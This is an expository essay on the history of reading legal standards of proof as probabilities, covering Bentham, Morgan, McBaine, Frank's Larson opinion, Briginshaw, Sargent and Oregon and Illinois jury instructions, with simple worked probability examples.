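# Expressing legal standards of proof as probabilities: the early proposals and the objections to them

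## The three standards of proof and what a probability could mean in a trial

A standard of proof is the level of persuasion that the law requires before a court may treat a disputed fact as proved. American courts use three: a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Judges explain these to jurors in words, and courts disagree about how to paraphrase them, or whether to paraphrase them at all. Between the 1930s and the early 1970s, several legal scholars and a few judges proposed reading the phrases as points on a scale of probability. They first ranked words and later used numbers.

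The proposals belong to what is now called legal probabilism, the view that probability theory can be used to analyse proof in court, including the standards of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) traces the underlying idea to the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and describes legal probabilism as still a minority view among legal scholars.

### Who must persuade whom, and how far

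The fact-finder at a trial is whoever decides the disputed facts, either a jury or a judge sitting alone. A party who makes a claim usually has two duties. The first is to produce enough evidence that a reasonable fact-finder could accept the claim. The judge enforces this duty and can end the case if the party doesn't meet it. For example, someone who sues a driver but offers no evidence of who was driving loses before any jury deliberates. The second duty is the burden of persuasion, which matters once the evidence is in. The party who bears it loses the issue unless they persuade the fact-finder to the required level. Lawyers often use "burden of proof" for either duty. Section 115 of the California Evidence Code uses the phrase for persuasion, and defines it as the obligation to establish "a requisite degree of belief" in the mind of the fact-finder.

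In one shipping case, the burden of persuasion decided the result. The *Popi M* sank in calm seas, and her owners claimed on their insurance, saying that a submarine had hit her. The trial judge thought this inherently improbable, but he accepted the submarine explanation because he had ruled out the kind of wear and tear that the insurers blamed. In the House of Lords in 1985, Lord Brandon held that the judge should have found the owners' case not proved. A judge who cannot tell what happened need not choose the better of two weak explanations, because the party with the burden of persuasion then loses.

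The preponderance of the evidence is the ordinary American civil standard, typically applied in disputes about money. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives for a food distributor had sued for unpaid overtime, and the company replied that they were "outside salesmen", whom the overtime law exempts. The company had to prove the exemption, and the lower courts had required clear and convincing evidence. The justices unanimously held that a preponderance was enough, because it is the default in civil litigation unless a statute, the Constitution or some unusually coercive government action requires more. Justice John Marshall Harlan gave the usual explanation of the standard in a separate opinion in *In re Winship* (1970), writing that the fact-finder must believe "that the existence of a fact is more probable than its nonexistence".

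Clear and convincing evidence is the standard for civil cases with more at stake than money. New York ended John and Annie Santosky's rights to three of their children under a statute that required only a "fair preponderance" of the evidence. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was unconstitutional and that the state needed clear and convincing evidence. The majority reasoned that a mistaken refusal to end parental rights leaves a child in an uneasy situation, while a mistaken termination destroys a family for good, and that a standard that splits the risk of error evenly doesn't account for this difference. Three years earlier, in *Addington v. Texas*, the Court had required the same standard for committing someone indefinitely to a mental hospital. It acknowledged there that people probably understand the difference between a preponderance and reasonable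 doubt better than they understand how either relates to the middle standard.

Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the standard for convicting someone of a crime, and since *Winship* the Constitution has expressly required it. The charge in that case was the theft of $112 from a pocketbook. Harlan recounts that the juvenile court judge openly said he was persuaded of the youth's guilt by a preponderance of the evidence but not beyond a reasonable doubt, so the choice of standard decided the case.

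Britain and Australia use the criminal standard too, and call the civil one the balance of probabilities. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), explains it as "more likely than not", and Lord Justice Toulson (2013), in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council*, wrote that it means the same as the American preponderance. English civil law has no middle standard. The UK Supreme Court has said it is settled that the balance of probabilities governs care proceedings, in which a local authority may take a child from its family. An American state that wants to end parental rights must therefore meet a higher standard of proof than an English authority that wants to take a child into care.

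### The scale from 0 to 1

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means a statement is certainly false and 1 means it is certainly true. Two tosses of a fair coin are enough to show the few rules of probability needed here.

The probability of heads on one toss of a fair coin is 1/2. By the complement rule, the probability that a statement is false is 1 minus the probability that it is true. By the product rule, the probability that two statements are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second *given that the first is true*. The first toss doesn't affect the second, so the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. By the complement rule, the probability of at least one tail in two tosses is 3/4.

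To see why the italicised condition matters, suppose someone lays the second coin down to match the first instead of tossing it. If the first is heads, the second is certain to be heads, so the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Multiplying the plain probabilities is correct only when the two statements are independent, meaning that learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other.

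Odds express the same information as a ratio, the probability that a statement is true against the probability that it is false:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The odds of getting two heads in two fair coin tosses are 1/4 to 3/4, or 1 to 3. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts the odds back to a probability, 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4.

Legal probabilists assign each standard a threshold that the probability of the claim must exceed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 0.5 for a preponderance of the evidence, somewhere from 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence, and 0.95 for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the last two only as illustrations. Expressed as odds, these thresholds are 1:1, between 3:1 and 4:1, and 19:1. Differences between high probabilities are easier to see in odds. For example, moving the criminal threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the required odds from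 19:1 to 99:1.

### How a past event can have a probability

Some judges deny that probability applies to a trial, because a trial is about the past. *Nulty* arose from a fire in 2005 at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes in England. The council that owned the centre blamed an electrician for dropping a cigarette end; an insurer blamed a live cable. The trial judge thought neither cause likely on its own, but he thought the cable much less likely than the cigarette and found for the council. On appeal, the council's barrister argued that when all the possible causes are known, a court should divide the probability among them and see whether any one exceeds 50 per cent. Toulson upheld the finding but rejected this method. He wrote that percentages can express the chance of a future event, but that nobody can properly speak of a 25 per cent chance that something has happened: "Either it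 has or it has not." Lord Hoffmann had taken a similar view in *In re B (Children)* (2008), where he described the law as "a binary system" whose only values are 0 and 1.

Toulson is right about the fire itself. It had one cause, which was already fixed by 2013. But the court's information was incomplete, and a probability can measure that as well. If you toss two coins and cover them with your hands as they land, you still have as much reason to put the probability of two heads at 1/4 as you did before the toss. If you lift one hand and see a head, the probability becomes 1/2. A friend who has peeked at both coins would put it at 0 or 1. These figures differ because they are based on different information about the same coins.

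Statisticians distinguish chance, the real unpredictability of future events, from uncertainty that is due only to ignorance. Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)*, a reply to *Nulty* on a University of Cambridge website, illustrates the distinction with the unborn child of Prince William and his wife. The child's sex was already fixed, but it still made sense to ask how probable a girl was. Harlan had reached the same position in *Winship* without using statistics. He wrote that a fact-finder cannot recover the past with certainty and can acquire only "a belief of what probably happened", and that the intensity of this belief can vary.

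Hoffmann's remark is a sensible description of what follows a finding. A court that thinks it 60 per cent likely that the defendant caused an injury treats that fact as established and awards full damages, rather than 60 per cent of them. But Hoffmann also provided for a tribunal "left in doubt", and a tribunal can be more or less doubtful.

Toulson had a better point about lists of causes, and the *Popi M* illustrates it. Suppose the judge had given the submarine a probability of 0.30, the insurers' mechanism 0.03, and all unidentified causes together 0.67. The submarine would be ten times as probable as the insurers' mechanism and still less likely than not. Someone who wrongly treated the two named causes as the only ones would put the submarine at 0.30/0.33, or about 0.91. False precision is therefore a real danger, but the arithmetic also exposes the mistake, so the danger is only a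 weak reason to reject probability rather than apply it carefully.

### Frequency, belief and support

The probability of a past event can mean different things. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) distinguishes five concepts of probability that share the same mathematics. One of them, physical chance, such as the chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute, has little to do with most trials. Three others are relevant to trials, and one example is enough to show how they differ.

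A borrower says that she repaid a loan in cash, and she has the burden of proving it to the jury. An audit of the lender's old files found that 60 of every 100 borrowers who said this had paid. She produces a receipt with the lender's signature, which a handwriting expert says is genuine. One juror disliked her as soon as she spoke, and thinks it 30 per cent likely that she paid.

The figure of 0.6 is a relative frequency, the share of cases of a given kind in which something happens. It describes a group and changes with the choice of group, since borrowers who hold signed receipts may have paid far more often than borrowers in general. The juror's 0.3 is a degree of belief, which measures one person's confidence. Both differ from the degree to which the evidence supports her claim. An authenticated receipt gives strong support, perhaps 0.95, whether or not this juror likes her.

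The juror who votes against the borrower has applied the standard correctly if it concerns belief alone, but has made a mistake if it concerns the support the evidence provides. Legal texts can be cited for both readings. California's code refers to belief in the mind of the fact-finder, and *Santosky* to "subjective certainty", while Toulson wanted a court satisfied "on rational and objective grounds". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most legal probabilists combine the two and mean a degree of belief based on the evidence. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo object that such numbers remain subjective and arbitrary. Defenders answer that a conscientious fact-finder weighs all the evidence, including any frequencies, and can give a range where a single figure would be falsely precise. This answer rules out voting on dislike, but it helps less when two careful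 jurors arrive at 0.6 and 0.8 on the same evidence, because the rules of probability don't determine which of them is wrong.

### What a number would be for

People who propose "putting a number on the standard" may mean any of three projects, and a successful objection to one may not apply to the others.

A judge might tell jurors to convict only if they are more than 95 per cent sure. Whether this is wise depends on how jurors would use the number, which experiments can help to determine. Jurors might apply it more consistently than they apply "reasonable doubt", or they might rely on a formula instead of their own judgement.

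A psychologist might use the number to describe how fact-finders already decide, on the theory that each forms something like a probability and compares it with a cut-off. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, observes that using probability theory in this field assumes that people naturally reason in accordance with it, and that not everyone accepts this assumption. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed instead that jurors build stories from the evidence and pick the best one for its coherence, completeness and fit with the evidence. If they are right, a threshold misdescribes how jurors think, but that would not show that jurors reach better verdicts without one.

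A theorist might use the number to analyse the rule's purpose. A higher threshold means fewer convictions of innocent people but more acquittals of guilty ones, so choosing a standard means trading one kind of mistake against the other. This is true even if jurors never hear a figure or think in figures. An objector to this use of the number therefore needs a different argument, for instance that a claim can be highly probable on the evidence and the claimant still not deserve to win.

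Harlan's opinion in *Winship* separates explaining the standards of proof from assigning them numbers. He quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody had yet found a way to measure the intensity of belief. He called the traditional phrases "quantitatively imprecise" but proposed no figure to replace them. Yet he explained the difference between the civil and criminal standards entirely by how often each kind of mistake would occur and how much harm it would do. Proof that jurors mishandle percentages would be a strong reason not to read them a number, but it would barely weaken that explanation.

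## From weighing evidence to degrees of belief: Bentham, Morgan and McBaine, 1827 to 1954

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, proposed a way to measure the intensity of belief long before Wigmore denied that anyone had found one. His *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* appeared in 1827, edited by John Stuart Mill. According to *The Background to Bentham on Evidence* (Lewis, 1990), the manuscripts Mill worked from have disappeared, so the book survives only in his printed version.

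### Bentham's thermometer

Bentham blamed ordinary speech for much of the trouble that courts had with testimony. One of his section headings in *The Works, Volume VI* (1843) refers to the "incapacity of ordinary language" for expressing degrees of persuasion. His remedy was a scale like a thermometer's, which Judge Jerome Frank described in a footnote to *Larson v. Jo Ann Cab Corp.* (1954), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. A court would grade each witness's testimony out of 10 degrees, or 1,000, and the degrees could be positive or negative. It could record its persuasion as "9 above", as people do when reading a thermometer. Bentham asked, "Has not justice its use as well as gas?", at a time when scientists already had instruments for measuring heat, light and gases.

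In Frank's account, the court reads Bentham's thermometer. *Bentham's Legacy*, an essay on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, instead describes witnesses reporting their own degrees of belief. A witness's degree of belief can differ widely from the court's. A witness who saw a man run past at dusk may be sure that it was the defendant, while a court that knows how poor the light was remains doubtful. A lying witness can also report any degree of belief he likes. If a verdict is to depend on a degree of belief, it therefore has to be the court's.

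Neither kind of reading is yet a probability. To convert one, suppose that zero means complete indecision, 10 above means certainty that the fact is true, 10 below means certainty that it is false, and the degrees are evenly spaced. Then

*p* = (reading + 10) / 20

and 9 above comes to 19/20, or 0.95. The even spacing is only an assumption, and nothing about a feeling of persuasion guarantees it.

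A bare scale also has no rule for combining witnesses. Suppose two witnesses each deserve a reading of 6 above zero, a probability of 0.8. Adding the readings gives 12, which is off the scale, and averaging them gives 6, as if the second witness had contributed nothing. Under probability theory, a court that begins at even odds and hears one of these witnesses moves to odds of 4:1. If the second witness saw the event separately, his evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16:1, which is a probability of about 0.94 and a reading of 8.8. If he is only repeating what the first witness told him, the odds stay at 4:1.

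Bentham was uneasy about giving the scale a top. A later section heading calls an infinite scale "inapplicable, though the only true one". Odds show the appeal of an infinite scale, since they can rise from 9:1 to 99:1 to 999:1 and beyond without reaching certainty, whereas a ten-degree scale puts certainty one degree above 9.

Lawyers quickly rejected the proposal. In 1833 Thomas Starkie, who had come first in mathematics in his year at Cambridge before writing a treatise on evidence, called the idea of representing such probabilities by numbers "visionary and chimerical." Schachtman Law treats this as the profession's final judgment, but also quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who suggested in 2004 that jurors report a probability of guilt instead of a verdict.

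Wigmore drew a broader conclusion than Starkie. He reasoned that nobody, including logicians and psychologists, had yet found a way to measure belief, so nobody could give jurors a sound method for examining their own. He concluded that courts should stop treating any particular form of words as decisive.

Wigmore's doubt is a good argument against measuring belief on a numerical scale. The odds at which a juror would bet can't measure her belief, because she can't sensibly bet on an event that nobody will ever be able to check. His doubt is a weaker argument against describing belief in words, because people can rank things that they can't measure. Geologists long ranked minerals by seeing which would scratch which, without any unit of hardness. Similarly, a juror who can't say whether she is at 0.7 or 0.8 may still know that she thinks the driver was probably careless and that she isn't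 nearly certain of it. The doubt does apply to comparisons between people, since nobody can check whether two jurors mean the same degree of belief by "nearly certain".

### What civil instructions left out

By the 1930s American scholars were asking what a verdict can establish. *The Nature of Judicial Proof* (1931), by the law professor Jerome Michael and the philosopher Mortimer Adler, treated proof in court as a matter of probability. On this view, which Harlan later shared, evidence can make a statement about a past event more or less probable but never certain. If every finding is only probable, standards of proof can differ in how probable a finding must be, and jurors need to know which degree of probability applies to their case.

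Edmund Morgan, an evidence scholar, complained in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1933 that judges in civil cases, unlike those in criminal cases, did not tell juries what state of mind the evidence had to produce. A typical judge told the jury that a preponderance meant evidence "of greater convincing force", not more witnesses or more testimony. "But he goes no farther," Morgan wrote. He found the same omission in instructions on clear and convincing evidence, and he called for new wording that would convey a distinct idea "to the average mind".

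The omission can change a verdict. In the *Popi M* example above, the invented probabilities were 0.30 for the submarine and 0.03 for the insurers' explanation. A juror who has heard only that the side with the more convincing evidence wins could easily compare the two stories and find for the owners, but she would find against them if she knew that a verdict for the owners requires her to think the submarine probably sank the ship.

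"Preponderance" suggests weighing because it comes from the Latin for "outweigh". The Oregon Supreme Court's *Riley Hill Gen. Contr. v. Tandy Corp.* (1987) recounts a period in English law when courts took the image almost literally, counting the witnesses on each side and giving each item of testimony a numerical weight. The opinion also notes that the name of the middle standard, "clear and convincing", mixes a description of the evidence with a description of its effect on someone who hears it. Evidence is clear if it is unambiguous, whether or not it is true, and the court observed that outside the law a statement may be very clear and convince nobody.

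A survey published in 1937 gave Morgan some support. Judge Wanamaker gave former jurors a list of propositions of law and asked which had been hardest to understand. Of the 681 who replied, 232 (about 34 per cent) chose "preponderance of evidence", more than chose anything else. The survey measured how hard jurors found the phrase, not whether they understood it. A juror who confidently took "preponderance" to mean the larger number of witnesses would have had no reason to choose it. The result also did not show that any other wording would do better.

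### McBaine's three phrases

J. P. McBaine proposed another wording in "Burden of Proof: Degrees of Belief", published in the *California Law Review* in 1944. He argued that the burden of proof concerns the degree of belief in the fact-finder's mind, and that "preponderance of the evidence" directs jurors' attention to the evidence instead. He reasoned that someone who must decide what happened without having been there can find only what "probably has happened", what "highly probably has happened" or what "almost certainly has happened". McCauliff records that McBaine cited Morgan at this point, so Morgan clearly influenced this part of his argument.

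Each phrase corresponds to one standard. In an ordinary civil suit, jurors would decide what probably happened. Where the law requires clear and convincing evidence, they would decide what highly probably happened, and in a criminal trial, what almost certainly happened. McBaine wanted judges to tell jurors the degree of belief their type of case required, so that jurors would not need to imagine a pair of scales. In a suit over a road accident, for example, a judge could tell jurors to find for the injured pedestrian if they believed that the driver had probably been careless and had probably caused the injury.

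McBaine claimed that these three hypotheses were the only "sound and defensible" ones. His premise, that nobody can know the past with certainty, doesn't support such a strong claim. It also allows levels such as "slightly more probable" or "very highly probable", and is as consistent with two levels or seven as with three. McBaine had three because American courts already used three standards, and he was giving those standards plainer names.

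The philosopher Susan Haack rejects the emphasis on the juror's mind. In *The Embedded Epistemologist*, reposted in 2017, she quotes a complaint much like Morgan's, that the two civil phrases "divert attention to the evidence", and replies that this "has things exactly backwards". She describes a juror who is absolutely certain that the defendant is guilty, but only because of something he learned outside the courtroom, and who therefore has a duty to vote for acquittal. The standards therefore cannot be degrees of confidence alone, and Haack takes them to be degrees of "rational credibility or warrant", meaning how well the admissible evidence supports the claim.

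Haack's juror is a decisive counterexample to any instruction that asks jurors only how sure they feel. But McBaine's phrases are easier to repair than his theory. "What probably happened" describes the event, not the juror's feelings, so a judge can meet most of Haack's objection by adding "on the evidence you have heard in this court". The juror must then decide what is probable without using anything he learned elsewhere. The amended phrase still specifies a level, which Morgan had found missing.

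### What the ladder fixes and what it leaves open

McBaine's ladder consists entirely of words, with no percentage on any rung. What follows from the words is an order. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the probabilities that a claim must exceed under the three standards, from lowest to highest, then

0.5 ≤ *a* < *b* < *c* < 1

The order of the standards is enough to settle some questions. A claim that meets a higher standard also meets every lower one. One jury can therefore acquit a man of assault and another can order him to pay damages for the same punch, without either being mistaken. The first jury may have thought he probably threw the punch but not been almost certain.

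Even the lowest figure requires some interpretation. "It will probably rain" can mean that rain is slightly more likely than not, or much more likely. "More probably true than false" is more precise because it compares the statement with its opposite. By the complement rule, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the statement's probability must exceed 0.5. This is the only figure that follows from the wording without a further decision.

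McBaine's words leave the other two thresholds open, since they fit 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 as well as 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999. A fact-finder who puts the probability of a fraud at 0.8 would find it proved on the first set but not on the second. The difference is even larger for the highest threshold, where both 0.95 and 0.999 could pass as "almost certainly". If the evidence in 1,000 criminal trials only just took the fact-finder past the threshold, and such beliefs were right as often as the figures imply, the first set would lead to about 50 convictions of innocent people and the second to about 1.

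Some writers would leave the figures out. Risinger, in *What Standards of Proof Imply We Want from Jurors*, argues that symbols and numbers are powerful when there are defensible values to put into them, but otherwise easily become "an act of mystification". He proposes explaining the standards to jurors partly by rank ordering, which is similar to McBaine's approach. If no one can defend 0.95 against 0.97, Risinger's warning is a fair reason for a judge not to announce either. But a legislature deciding how many mistaken convictions to tolerate can't tell from a rank ordering alone whether it has chosen 50 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000.

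McBaine had doubts about the highest standard. According to Frank, he thought that "beyond a reasonable doubt" puzzled ordinary people far less than the civil phrase did, and he approved of the common view that no explanation of it helps a jury. If so, it is hard to see how "almost certainly" could help unless it replaced the old phrase altogether. His case for new wording was strongest for civil trials, where Morgan had located the gap.

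### A taxi at Columbus Circle

In *Larson*, a sceptical judge reviewed the wording of a civil jury instruction. A man hit by a taxi while crossing a street in New York had sued the cab company. The trial judge told the jurors that the plaintiff had to prove his case by a preponderance of the credible evidence, so they needed "a degree of conviction" in his favour. If they were "in a quandary or in doubt" and couldn't make up their minds, the plaintiff had failed.

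The jurors came back to ask whether they had to decide "on the basis of proof beyond the shadow of a doubt". The judge replied that he had never used that phrase, and that nobody could settle this case beyond a doubt on its evidence. He repeated that they needed a degree of conviction. In front of the jury, the plaintiff's lawyer tried to get him to add that the conviction need only weigh in the plaintiff's favour, by no particular amount. The judge said that it certainly had to weigh in the plaintiff's favour, but "I have no views on the quantity of it". He said the shadow of a doubt "was dragged out of a dream". The jury found for the company.

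The jurors may have got the idea from criminal trials or from the judge's own remark about being "in doubt". McCauliff points to the judge's use of the word "conviction" without explaining that it meant belief and not a criminal verdict. The judge had done part of what Morgan wanted by describing a state of mind, but he had not said how strong the belief must be, which is what the jurors asked. He could have answered them by saying, "You must think that the driver was probably careless."

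On appeal, the plaintiff complained only about the trial judge's repeated talk of conviction. Courts had earlier treated "convince" as too demanding a word for ordinary civil cases, reasoning that it suggests a standard between a preponderance and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Writing for the Second Circuit, Frank said that judges should keep avoiding the word. But he doubted that jurors noticed such fine distinctions, and he upheld the verdict because the trial judge had also used the correct phrase and the plaintiff's lawyer had not objected at the time.

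Frank's opinion is mostly about language. He wrote that "preponderance" is a metaphor, and that a metaphor becomes dangerous when people take it literally. He called both Bentham's thermometer and a recent proposal by the lawyer Lee Loevinger, which he considered similar, "fatuous". He was more polite about McBaine, whose suggestion "may sound promising", but he noted that McBaine had apparently never tried his phrases on laypeople.

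This was a fair criticism, since McBaine was predicting what jurors would understand. But judges had not tested "preponderance" before adopting it either, and the only survey Frank cited counted against it. Frank also called his fellow judges naive for assuming that they knew what a word meant to people on the street, and he urged them to find out and revise their instructions accordingly. Until there were satisfactory results, he would keep the traditional wording. That is a defensible rule for an appeals court, which has to decide cases while it waits, but it is no reason to think the old phrase clearer than McBaine's. Researchers later did what Frank had asked for by running experiments on jury instructions, including numerical ones.

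Frank also raised a doubt in the opinion about testing itself, but it is too sweeping. He suspected that no poll could show how twelve particular jurors would understand a phrase, because meanings vary from one social group to another. If so, no wording could pass his test, and McBaine's failure to attempt it would hardly matter. A survey can still show that one phrase misleads more people than another without predicting what one jury will do.

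Frank also questioned whether perfectly clear legal language would be desirable, and cited the critic I. A. Richards on the "resources of ambiguity". An ambiguous phrase lets courts adapt an old rule to new conditions without announcing a change. That may be useful in a statute that has to last a century. But if a standard of proof is ambiguous, one jury may require a bare probability and another near certainty on similar evidence, even though nobody decided that the two cases should come out differently. Laurence Tribe later objected, on other grounds, to standards stated as numbers.

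McCauliff thought the Larson jurors had also exposed a weakness in McBaine's plan. McBaine set out his three phrases as (a), (b) and (c), but a judge would read a jury only the one for its own case. McCauliff believed that jurors want "the whole alphabet", including being told that theirs is an ordinary civil suit of type (a) and not a criminal case of type (c). Jurors who hear only one phrase have to guess where it ranks among the three.

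The problem is probably worst for the middle phrase. A juror who has never heard of the other standards can still understand "probably", but will wonder how high "highly probably" is. A judge can therefore largely solve the problem by telling jurors about more of the other standards. The Ninth Circuit's current civil instruction, *1.7 Burden of Proof*, does this for clear and convincing evidence by defining the standard and adding that it is higher than a preponderance. McCauliff's objection is thus a good reason to add a sentence to McBaine's instructions, but not to return to the image of scales.

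### The wording in codes and pattern instructions

By the time Frank was considering *Larson*, the Uniform Rules of Evidence, a model code for the states, already used the traditional phrases. Under Rule 1, a party might have to prove a fact by a preponderance of the evidence, by clear and convincing evidence or beyond a reasonable doubt. McBaine criticised the rule in the *UCLA Law Review* in 1954. He thought all these burdens were degrees of belief, and argued that listing two phrases that refer to evidence with one that refers to doubt encouraged readers to think that some burdens concern a quantity of evidence and others a state of mind.

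The California Evidence Code, enacted in 1965, is closer to McBaine's view, since section 115 defines every burden of proof by a degree of belief. However, it keeps the old names for the levels and doesn't use his terms "probable" and "highly probable". McBaine had published his theory in a California journal two decades earlier, which makes a connection plausible but doesn't establish one.

Section 115 also provides that a party may only need to "raise a reasonable doubt" about a fact. McBaine's terms "probably", "highly probably" and "almost certainly" cannot express this burden, because they all describe claims that are more likely to be true than false. If proof beyond a reasonable doubt required a probability above 0.95, then by the complement rule a defendant could raise a reasonable doubt by showing a probability of 0.05 that the facts were otherwise. He could therefore succeed with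 an explanation that was probably false.

In 1958, the Oregon Supreme Court set out nearly the same scale as McBaine's in *Cook v. Michael*. Illinois uses similar wording in its pattern instructions, the standard texts that judges read to juries.

| Standard | McBaine, 1944 | *Cook v. Michael*, 1958 | Illinois pattern instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | probably has happened | more probably true than false | more probably true than not true |
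| Clear and convincing evidence | highly probably has happened | highly probable | firm and abiding belief that it is highly probable |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | almost certainly has happened | almost certainly true | no definition allowed |

McCauliff wrote in 1982 that nobody had adopted McBaine's suggestions. By then Oregon had been using this very similar wording for 24 years, although its judges may not have taken it from him.

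Oregon's courts had reason to want a fixed formula. Before *Cook*, they had described the proof needed for fraud as "clear and satisfactory", "clear and explicit", "a clear preponderance" and "nothing short of cogency", among other phrases. In *Riley Hill*, the Oregon Supreme Court called the result a "mishmash". A contractor in that case had bought a Radio Shack computer for his bookkeeping and sued the seller for fraud. The trial judge told the jury that the contractor needed clear and convincing evidence and also that he needed a preponderance. He won, but nobody could tell which standard the jury had applied, and the appeal courts ordered a new trial. The supreme court held that he had to prove the deceit itself by clear and convincing evidence and his damages by a preponderance. Jurors in such a case have to apply both standards, so the judge has to explain both.

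Two other Oregon appeals show how the probability wording was used in ordinary cases. A statute defined "satisfactory evidence" as evidence that produces "moral certainty or conviction in an unprejudiced mind". In *Stewart v. Pulido* (1960), the Oregon Supreme Court explained that *Cook* had equated moral certainty with proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which made the statutory definition far too demanding for a civil jury. In *Larson*, too, a phrase for a state of mind suggested something close to the criminal standard. In *McPherson v. Cochran* (1966), the trial judge had asked for the greater weight of "substantial" evidence, and the plaintiff objected that the adjective raised the standard of proof. The supreme court found no error, because the judge had added that the facts must be "more probably true than false", which put the matter "in proper perspective".

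Willamette University's *In re Ellis/Rosenbaum* (2015), a summary of a disciplinary case against lawyers, still uses the Oregon wording, in which clear and convincing evidence means "highly probable."

In *Burdens of Proof*, the Illinois judge Ronald Spears (2007) explains that judges and lawyers in the state may not define reasonable doubt for a jury. Jurors therefore have to work out for themselves how a standard about the possibility of doubt relates to the two lower standards, which concern how probable it is that a claim is true. Spears reports that percentages for the standards have never won general acceptance, but that lawyers have compared the three standards to positions on a football field, with the first just past the 50-yard line, the second at the opponent's 25 or 30, and the third almost at the goal line. An American football field is 100 yards long, so jurors who follow the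 game in effect hear just over 50, 70 to 75, and nearly 100 per cent.

The middle definition in Illinois requires jurors to have a "firm and abiding belief" that the claim is "highly probable". The Ninth Circuit instruction has the same structure but uses "firm belief or conviction". If a probability is simply a degree of belief, "highly probable" already states how strongly the juror must believe the claim, and it is unclear what "firm" adds. The definition makes better sense if "highly probable" describes how well the evidence supports the claim and "firm" describes the juror's confidence in that assessment. On that reading, a juror who thinks the evidence probably makes a fraud highly probable, but keeps changing her mind about it, should find that the claimant has not proved the fraud.

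## Percentages in judges' opinions and the demand for actual belief, 1938 to 1963

McBaine assumed, in his lowest standard of proof, that a juror who thinks a claim is probably true believes it strongly enough for a civil verdict. A few years before he published that standard, judges in Australia and Massachusetts had rejected this assumption. They held that a fact-finder can think a claim is more likely true than false without believing it, and that the claim then fails.

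### Briginshaw and "actual persuasion"

Frederick Briginshaw asked the Supreme Court of Victoria for a divorce on the ground that his wife, Clarice, had committed adultery. The couple had separated, and she was working in Tasmania as a hairdresser under her maiden name. At a dance there in June 1937 she met a young bank clerk, who drove her back to her hotel. By his account, they talked in the car for about twenty minutes and he kissed her twice. The husband's case depended on a hired inquiry agent and a woman who had volunteered to help him, who both swore that the clerk had confessed to adultery. The clerk and Clarice denied it.

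In *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938), a husband petitioned for divorce on the ground of adultery. The trial judge, Martin, thought all the witnesses had given their evidence well, and wrote, "I do not know what to believe." He said that in a civil case he might well have found the probabilities in the husband's favour, but he dismissed the petition because the evidence did not satisfy him beyond reasonable doubt. The High Court of Australia held that the criminal standard does not apply to adultery in a divorce case, but four of the five judges still ruled against the husband. Only Chief Justice Latham wanted a new trial, because Martin had never decided the case on the right standard.

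Justice Owen Dixon, whose reasoning later courts remembered, wrote that a court "must feel an actual persuasion" that something happened before finding it proved. It could not rely on "a mere mechanical comparison of probabilities independently of any belief in its reality". Dixon read the remark by Martin, the trial judge, to mean that Martin at most leaned towards adultery and had never come to believe in it. On that reading, the husband lost under the civil standard too.

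Dixon also thought courts should be harder to persuade on some questions than on others. A court can decide between two possible dates for an event on evidence that would not support an accusation of serious wrongdoing. He told courts to consider how serious the allegation is, how unlikely the event was to begin with, and the consequences of the finding. He did not regard this as a third standard of proof, and called it fortunate that the common law had never developed one. An American court would typically require clear and convincing evidence for a fraud claim, whereas Dixon kept the claim under the civil standard but expected better evidence before a judge felt persuaded.

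His colleagues also avoided numbers. Latham thought degrees of conviction really differ, but he wrote that no "mathematical scale" exists for them. Justice Rich wanted the court to have a "comfortable satisfaction" that it had reached the right conclusion. Neither he nor Dixon said how strong the persuasion had to be, a question the jurors in *Larson* asked sixteen years later.

### Coloured cars and a missing kayaker

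Massachusetts adopted a similar test in a dispute over a $5,000 accident policy. In September 1934 Upham Sargent, a fit and experienced traveller of 21, set off alone in a kayak down the Nottaway River in Canada, a long run of rapids among boulders. Nobody saw him again. Local people found his paddle beside a whirlpool that October and part of the kayak the following May. A government geologist testified that one man in a loaded kayak could not get down the river without drowning, though he conceded that Sargent might have reached the shore and starved. The trial judge directed a verdict for the insurer.

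In *Sargent v. Massachusetts Accident Co.*, Justice Lummus (1940), writing for a majority of the state's highest court, reversed that ruling, and the claimant won. He explained that proportions alone are not enough. To prove a claim, the claimant must produce "actual belief in its truth, derived from the evidence", even if some doubts remain. For example, a court can't find that a particular undescribed car is coloured because coloured cars made this year outnumber black ones, or that a particular man did not die of cancer because only a minority of men do.

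Lummus offered these as examples of chances that "somewhat favor" a conclusion, but the cancer example needn't fit that description. If one man in ten died of cancer, the odds would be 9:1 that any given man had died of something else, far more than a slight preponderance. In both examples, the evidence describes a group and contains nothing about the particular car or man. The Sargent claim, by contrast, had evidence about the particular case: a paddle, some wreckage and a known route. Lummus therefore required both a state of mind and a kind of evidence, and his examples illustrate only the second. His court later applied the passage in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), a bus case that became central to the dispute over bare statistical evidence.

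The words "derived from the evidence" also rule out the certainty of Haack's juror, which came from outside the courtroom.

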